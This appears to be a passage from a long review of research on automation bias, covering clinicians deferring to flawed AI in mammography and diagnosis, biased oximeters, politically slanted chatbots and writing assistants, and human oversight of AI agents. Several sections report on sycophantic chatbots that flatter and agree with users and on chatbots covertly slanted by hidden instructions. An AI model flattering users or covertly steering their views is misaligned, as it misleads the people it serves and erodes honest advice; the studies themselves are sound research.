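In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
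|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. When the system suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists were also swayed more than the others. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were reacting to a simulated system. The system was also wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, a high error rate for software a hospital would consider buying.

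AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, interpreted the same images with a commercial AI tool. In the final analysis of 60 cases, the readers' median detection rate for the 14 cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Because the readers had first judged these cases without help, this is much better evidence of over-reliance than a comparison between right and wrong suggestions.

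The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. In the 14 cases where the tool marked healthy tissue as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool's scores may explain this. On one healthy mammogram, it scored the marked areas 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, which would also be deference, though it helped in this case.

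Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixated on the images less often when the tool had missed a cancer (0.44 times per second, against 0.47 without the tool). The difference is small, but it suggests that they searched less carefully when the tool found nothing. If readers behave this way, they would have difficulty correcting a tool that misses disease more often in one group, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look again. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, gives a likely example. Skin-disease models trained mostly on light skin perform worse on darker skin, and so do the dermatologists who label the training images.

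In one study of brain scans, false AI findings misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each comparison included only 30 readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

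Doctors can also defer to an AI when deciding on treatment, even after a correct diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging and showed trainee doctors wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate, which an evaluation of their grades alone would have missed.

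### A model that used the wrong evidence

The mistakes made by the systems in these imaging studies did not necessarily fall on a particular group. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built systematic bias into a model. They showed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

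University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also received explanations in the form of heat maps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. The age-based model's map highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, even though pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

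Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. The heat maps seemed to recover about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the 95% interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference or prevented more than half of the loss. Clinicians still did clearly worse with the biased model and its heat maps than without AI. This is a problem for regulators because guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

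A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used, but not what it inferred from them. To discover the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that they indicated age, and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for disease. Recruiters in the European hiring trial could see their AI's bias much more easily, yet they did not follow the AI any less. A clearer explanation might therefore help clinicians see a bias without making them rely on the model any less.

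This experiment measured overall accuracy, not the gap between old and young patients, so it doesn't show how much the bias affected each group. It also can't show whether clinicians were more vulnerable to systematic errors than to random ones.

### Telling clinicians what to do or what the risk is

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) measured bias by group and varied the wording of the advice. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 lay people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, which they were told to do only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned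 that he was Muslim.

Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a language model that was equally likely to suggest the police for every group, or from one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on just 2,000 short sentences was enough to create this bias. Prescriptive advice recommended calling for either police or medical help, while descriptive advice either flagged the call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

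The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means participants treated the two groups alike, and a higher value means they called the police more often for the group in the first column.

| | No AI | Biased AI, prescriptive | Biased AI, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men, clinicians | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men, clinicians | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| African-American men, lay people | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
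| Muslim men, lay people | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four values in the prescriptive column differ significantly from 1. If a clinician called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical training made no clear difference.

The wording had its clearest effect on whether clinicians followed the biased model's suggestion to call the police. When the model recommended calling them outright, the odds that a clinician did so were 2.8 times as high as when it did not. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the odds hardly changed (odds ratio 0.87), and the 95% intervals for the two figures do not overlap. The evidence that wording changed how clinicians treated African-American men is weaker, because the intervals for the two wordings overlap considerably.

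Perceived objectivity does not easily explain this. Both messages came from the same kind of model, and the flag for violence sounds more neutral and factual than the instruction to call the police. If people deferred because the output seemed factual, the flag should have influenced them at least as much as the instruction. An instruction leaves less to decide, and rejecting it is a visible act of disobedience. The "mandatory" label in Allegheny County may have worked the same way.

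Descriptive wording also makes clinicians less likely to follow a good model. They followed the unbiased model's flags (odds ratio 1.57), but less than its outright recommendations (2.74). Adam and colleagues do not know why clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. They suggest that the biased model raised so many flags that calling the police each time seemed unreasonable. If so, a model with a subtler bias might have had more influence.

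The summaries also stated each man's race outright, which may have made participants more guarded. The researchers acknowledge that a name, a voice or a photograph might have revealed prejudice even without AI.

### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

All of these experiments measured decisions made while the advice was on the screen. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Students and online volunteers classified images of invented tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The simulated AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other. People working without the AI found these samples fairly easy to classify.

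In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had the AI's help misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those without it. When the AI's users then worked without it, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. They also leaned towards the AI's error when they judged new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

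The third experiment, with 197 people, varied whether participants worked with the AI first or second. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the difficult samples wrong, and then 33% without it. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they used the AI, so practicing without it first did not protect them. Four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

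Vicente and Matute start from the premise that people tend to see AI as objective and impartial, but they measured how accurate, helpful and trustworthy participants found it. In the first two experiments, people who thought the AI was more accurate copied more of its errors. In the third there was no such link, so belief in the AI does not consistently explain the copying. Participants may have learned the wrong rule from repeated examples. A clinician could learn a wrong rule the same way, although years of experience might make her harder to mislead than someone who had just learned to classify imaginary cells.

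Warnings helped in this setting. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), telling people that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong reduced copying more than telling them that 80% were right. A general warning about errors and biases also helped. Even so, people who had the AI and a warning made more errors than people who had no AI. The warnings may have been useful because participants could count the cells and see when the AI was wrong, unlike the jurors who read the Wisconsin court's warnings.

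### Doctors who consult language models

A language model gives its advice in fluent prose instead of a score or a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

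Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because no group worked without AI, this difference combines the harm to doctors misled by errors with the help that correct advice gave the others.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, tested a remedy. Some doctors saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This may work well for errors that only one model makes. But if all the models share a bias against a group of patients,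 the light could turn green for biased advice and make doctors more likely to follow it.

Doctors might also follow the same advice more readily for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025). Fifty American doctors watched an actor describe chest pain and answered four questions about diagnosis and treatment. Half of the doctors saw a white man, and the other half saw a Black woman who spoke the same lines. After each answer, the doctors received advice from GPT-4 and could change the answer.

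| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The doctors improved by about 18 points in both groups, so there was no sign of selective adherence. The initial gap, which favoured the Black woman, was almost unchanged after the advice. An earlier study with the same videos, by contrast, had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that their doctors may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. With only 25 doctors in each group and one medical case, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. GPT-4's advice also did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so the trial did not test how doctors respond to biased advice.

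Researchers disagree about how often language models give biased medical advice. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models the same pain cases, changing only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The models differed far more from one another. For the same white male patient, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. By contrast, UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes an analysis of over 1.7 million responses in which recommendations varied with race, gender, income and housing. The two findings may both be right, because the studies covered different medical decisions and Young and Matthews could not rule out sizeable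 differences in opioid prescribing.

### A care programme that predicted costs

Some of the best evidence from actual care concerns a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for a programme of extra support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

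The gap arose because the algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much a patient's care would cost as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. It could predict costs equally well for both groups and still be biased as a measure of illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

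Doctors had a chance to correct this. The system automatically identified patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, but referred those between the 55th and 96th percentiles to their doctors, who could recommend a patient they knew to be sicker than his score implied.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with two simulations. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses among those with similar scores would have produced one that was 26.9% Black. The actual figure was 19.2%. On this measure, the share of the correctable gap that human review removed was

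(19.2 − 18.3) / (26.9 − 18.3) ≈ 10%

Even that small improvement could easily have been due to chance. The comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement, because administrative rules and patients' choices also affect who enrols. The study also did not measure whether doctors thought the score was objective. They may have assumed that a "risk score" measured illness, which would be a misunderstanding of the number, not a belief that machines are neutral. Like recruiters who check one file at a time, they had little chance of noticing the pattern.

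### Oxygen readings and skin colour

A measuring instrument can give biased readings without any learning algorithm. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it is loaded with oxygen. With each heartbeat, fresh arterial blood enters the finger and changes how much light gets through. The device calculates

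R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

It then converts R into an oxygen level using a formula that the manufacturer fitted to data from volunteers whose blood oxygen was also measured directly. A lower R means more oxygen.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Dividing the pulsing signal by the steady one should cancel its effect, but the correction is imperfect, and manufacturers calibrated many devices on groups with few dark-skinned volunteers. As a result, the oximeter tends to overstate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that dangerously low oxygen that the device misses is three times as common in Black patients as in white patients. The best-known figures come from a 2020 study led by Michael Sjoding, who later helped lead the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. When the oximeter showed 92%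 to 96%, a blood test found that the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

These errors affect treatment because hospitals use oxygen levels to decide who needs it. In a 2022 study of patients with COVID-19, Fawzy and colleagues estimated that hospitals recognised Black patients' eligibility for treatment a median of about an hour later than white patients'. In January 2025 the FDA proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The minimum in its 2013 guidance was ten people.

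An oximeter comes close to the self-recording instruments that nineteenth-century scientists admired. Its apparent objectivity probably plays some part in doctors' trust, but these studies measured the readings and their consequences, not what doctors believed. Doctors also had a more practical reason to accept the readings, since checking one requires drawing blood from an artery, which is slower and more painful. A normal reading gives them little reason to do that. The bias can also spread to any AI model that uses oximeter readings as an input.

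### When clinicians ignore the machine

Clinicians usually reject some kinds of automated advice. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts from prescribing software, which warns about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the software often warned about minor or already known problems. But a clinician who dismisses dozens of useless alerts may also dismiss an important one.

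Clinicians tend to dismiss drug alerts but follow mammography tools, and saving effort explains this difference better than the apparent neutrality of calculations. Drug alerts also apply fixed rules to recorded facts, so if clinicians followed computers because they seem neutral, they should follow alerts too. But an alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, and dismissing it is the quickest way to continue. A mammography tool that shows no mark gives a reader an excuse to stop searching.

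Doctors also underuse advice that would help them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model and let the others use only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had no access to it.

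A trial in real consultations also found no sign of wholesale copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient, and did little better than chance. This test could still miss occasional deference, because a doctor who adopts one wrong suggestion in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern.

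*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, warns of algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment on chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. This does not contradict the mammography results, because a radiologist can give too little weight to a correct prediction when she is confident and too much to an incorrect one when she is unsure.

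Past experience may contribute to the distrust. A senior radiologist involved in a mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, said that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software and might be prejudiced against AI as a result. Radiologists can see when software marks healthy tissue, but a doctor looking at a normal oxygen reading or a low cost-based score has no such sign when the number is wrong.

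## Chatbots that users take to be neutral

A doctor who doubts an oxygen reading can order a blood test. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a law is a good idea, or which person was at fault in a quarrel, gets several paragraphs instead of a number, and often nothing that happens later will show whether the answer was right.

Such an answer can also be slanted without containing a false statement. For example, some American states offer covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is legally harder to end. One chatbot might dwell on couples who stay together and mention abused spouses in its last sentence, while another does the reverse. Studies of chatbots therefore usually define bias as a slant towards one side of an argument, or towards the user, rather than as errors that affect one group.

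A chatbot can also describe itself as balanced, and some users think of it that way without being told. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) quotes a user who said a chatbot's responses were "based on analysis and data, not human emotions".

### Political choices

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a slanted chatbot changes people's political choices. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They created the slant with hidden instructions and did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

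In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One topic, such as covenant marriage, usually appeals to conservatives, and the other, such as a 1900 wildlife protection law, usually appeals to liberals. In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the chatbot a draft budget, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows how far the budgets moved, in percentage points of the total, when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party.

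| | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8 points of the budget towards the other party's priorities. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the change in education funding was statistically significant in both groups, as were the changes in veterans' funding among Democrats and public safety funding among Republicans. The other four changes were not significant at the 5% level.

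On the obscure topics, chatbots biased against participants' own party moved their opinions toward the chatbot's bias in three of four comparisons with the neutral chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot shifted in a conservative direction on both topics. On the conservative topic, their odds of a larger conservative shift were exp(0.98) ≈ 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less favourable to the conservative topic but no more favourable to the liberal one. Fisher and colleagues think the liberal topic showed no effect because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in a liberal direction on it.

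About 54% of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised afterwards that it was biased. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who missed the bias, although a sample this small could miss a moderate difference. Some participants may have noticed the bias only when the researchers asked about it. People who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected in one comparison, Democrats' views on the conservative topics, and there were weaker signs of this for two budget items. This only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that AI education could protect people, because participants rated their own knowledge and most of the other comparisons showed no such effect.

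If people had followed the chatbot because it seemed neutral, those who saw the bias should have discounted its advice. The conversations suggest why they may not have been able to. All three versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. A user can notice that a chatbot leans conservative without knowing which considerations it has left out, especially on a topic she has never heard of. In the first task, about 81% of opening questions simply asked what the topic was.

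The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have resisted the same slant from a person.

### Writing assistants and warnings

Software that completes people's sentences can influence their views without answering any questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, they were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. Their answers to a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's side.

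Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The news site Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most users considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and that most rejected outright the idea that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

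Most participants thought the biased assistant was balanced, but that belief may not be what changed their minds, since a warning that the assistant was biased made no difference. The assistant also influenced them more than the same suggestions shown as static text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. People who have just argued for a position in their own words have a reason to believe it that has little to do with the software's reputation.

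Vicente and Matute's warnings about AI errors worked better, but their participants could check the AI's answers against the images. Users of a writing assistant have no similar way to find the arguments it never suggested.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

In those experiments, the researchers chose the slant in advance, whatever the user thought. A sycophantic chatbot's slant depends on the user, because it tends to agree with and flatter whoever is talking to it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

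In one of three further experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that had been instructed either to treat the user's behaviour as justified or to disapprove of it. People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. Because both versions took a side, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. A neutral version might not have solved this, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

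Another of the experiments, with 801 people, measured perceived objectivity directly, which few studies of deference have done. Participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. The researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had. This label made no significant difference to the reply's influence, although people trusted the AI less and rated its reply lower in quality. Approval made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and this effect was stronger among those who considered their adviser objective.

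This supports part of the critics' second claim, because participants who considered the adviser objective tended to be influenced more. It does not show that seeming objective increases a machine's influence more than a person's. Cheng and colleagues also measured participants' belief in the adviser's objectivity without varying it, so some may have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them.

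### Agreement mistaken for objectivity

There is good evidence that people judge a chatbot's objectivity partly by whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots. Some chatbots were instructed to affirm participants' views and others to question them, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Talking to an agreeing chatbot also made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeing one had the opposite effect.

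Participants correctly saw bias in the chatbot that had instructions to challenge them, but they missed the same kind of bias in the chatbot that took their side.

Users of a sycophantic chatbot believe it is objective partly because it agrees with them, whereas in the usual account people defer to a machine because they already believe it is objective. Someone who thinks her opinion on gun control simply follows from the facts will tend to assume that sources sharing it are factual and others are biased. If she calls the chatbot objective because it agrees with her, her belief in its objectivity can't be the reason she holds the opinion. This resembles selective adherence, except that a sycophantic chatbot gives every user advice she already likes, so she doesn't have to choose which advice to follow.

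Weight on advice also can't measure deference when a chatbot agrees with the user, because she already holds the opinion it gives her. She may still become more certain and believe that a neutral source has checked her view.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, one participant rated a chatbot unreliable because it had corrected a mistaken theory that the participant still believed. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) finds that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts depend partly on whether the verdicts match their beliefs and partly on their general attitude to AI.

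This pattern does not always hold. In an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of written comments on approving chatbots and 8% of those on disapproving ones. Comments are a cruder measure than ratings, because people can think a chatbot is fair without writing it down. People may also accept criticism more readily in a private quarrel than in a political argument. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants thought that always agreeing made a chatbot less credible, though one attributed its agreement to his "making good points" about driverless cars.

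### Why one-sided evidence misleads careful people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how confirmation from a chatbot can mislead someone who reasons well. The chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory, but the user treats them as a fair sample of the world.

Suppose she is trying to guess the rule behind a set of number sequences. She suspects "even numbers that rise by two", but the real rule is just "even numbers". To keep the arithmetic simple, say that 50 possible sequences fit her rule and 1,000 fit the real one. The chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12, which fits both. If it had picked a sequence at random from those allowed by the rule, this one would have had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing under her rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the real one:

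(1/50) / (1/1,000) = 20

The example therefore multiplies the odds of her wrong theory against the right one by 20. A second example of the same kind multiplies them by 20 again, for a combined factor of 400. Her only error is assuming that nobody chose the examples to suit her.

In an experiment with 557 people on a task of this kind, only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted it. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The model shows how believing a source is impartial could do harm even if every example is correct, but the result doesn't prove that participants believed this. Some may not have thought about where the examples came from.

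The choice of facts seems to matter more than flattery in political conversations. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports that biased information strongly affected people's views of ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and that a flattering tone had a smaller effect.

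### Distrust of moral advice from machines

People often trust moral advice less when they know it comes from an AI. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with over 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. They also had less trust in advisers who gave utilitarian advice, such as accepting harm to a few people for the greater good.

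Other researchers had participants read justifications for moral choices without telling them whether a person or a language model had written each one. Participants guessed the source and said whether they agreed with the justification. They guessed correctly less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed that an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Yet they had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral cases they favoured the machine's. Since participants formed their own beliefs about the source, this may be another case of people judging a source by whether they agree with it. Some may have disliked an argument first and then concluded that a machine must have written it.

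This distrust can weaken with experience. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study at the University of Pennsylvania's business school in which people felt more positive about ethical advice from AI because they saw how good it could be. Most people would still not prefer to get such advice from a computer. Recognizing that the advice is good is different from believing that the adviser is impartial.

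These results are evidence against the idea that people generally see machines as neutral moral judges. They are weaker evidence that people resist a machine's influence, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment trusted the AI less than a person but followed its advice just as much. The radiologists who gave AI advice lower ratings behaved similarly. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) take a middle position in the title of their paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

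### What a claim of neutrality can establish

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. The order applies to government purchases, so it doesn't require the chatbots that the public uses to be neutral.

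A developer can support a claim of neutrality with tests. *IssueBench* (2025), a large collection of test questions, combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for requests such as writing an essay or an article:

212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts

A good result on a test like this is evidence that a model has no consistent lean on those issues when people ask it to write about them. It is much better evidence than a chatbot's own claim to be balanced, which is just more text from the same system.

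But a model can have no lean on average and still be biased in every conversation. Imagine a chatbot that praises gun control to supporters, which a tester scores as +1, and criticises it to opponents, which scores −1. If half of its users are on each side, its average slant is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0

A tester would find this bias only by asking the chatbot the same question while posing as users with different opinions. A rule against intentional partisanship might not cover it, because the chatbot favours no party and the bias can arise without anyone intending it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can arise when developers train models to satisfy users.

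A chatbot that tests as neutral can still change users' opinions. Fisher and colleagues gave their chatbots the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that measures economic and social views. The neutral version refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, yet it moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics. This shift may have been a reasonable response to accurate information, so it does not prove that the chatbot was biased. But it means that a test of a model's stated opinions is a poor guide to its effect on users.

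None of these experiments tested whether an official finding of neutrality would make people defer more. The European recruiters who learned that their AI was fair followed it no more often than those who had read a warning about theirs, so an official finding might also have little effect on what people do.

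## People who oversee more capable AI systems

Companies increasingly ask people to supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing it until it works. The overseer may approve each step, check the finished work, or both.

Most of the evidence on deference comes from tools simpler than AI agents. A judge can assess a defendant without a risk score, but someone reviewing an agent's statistical analysis may be unable to do the analysis herself. Virginia's sentencing tool was little better than chance, whereas a good agent may be wrong once in a hundred tasks. Unlike a risk score, an agent also gives fluent reasons for its choices. Another AI system may check the agent's work first, so that a person sees only what that system flags.

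Findings about the overseer's situation are the most likely to carry over to more capable AI systems. Judges, immigration officers and radiologists deferred more when disagreeing was risky or troublesome, or when nothing on the screen prompted a second look. An overseer of agents can face the same conditions. People's success in correcting errors is less likely to carry over. Allegheny County's screeners caught wrong scores because they knew facts the tool had missed, and a person who understands the task less well than the agent does will know fewer such facts. These are extrapolations, and researchers have tested only some of them on agents.

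### When almost every output is right

Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 1,000 applications for a benefit, and 10 of the decisions are wrong. A reviewer catches 6 of those but also overturns 5% of the 990 correct ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 6 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| Reviewer approves | 4 | 940.5 | 944.5 |

The share of her rejections that are justified is

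6 / 55.5 ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. If a colleague takes a second look at every case she rejects, she will hear eight times out of nine that the AI was right. She will seldom hear about the four errors she approved. Experience therefore teaches her to stop rejecting, even though she catches most of the errors.

A manager who counts correct decisions would teach her the same lesson. With her review, 946.5 of the 1,000 decisions are right at first, compared with 990 if she approves everything. Her work is worth having only if

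6 × (cost of a wrong decision) > 49.5 × (cost of a needless rejection)

which means that a wrong decision has to be more than about eight times as costly. That is probably true for a family that loses its income, but the manager may mostly notice the delays.

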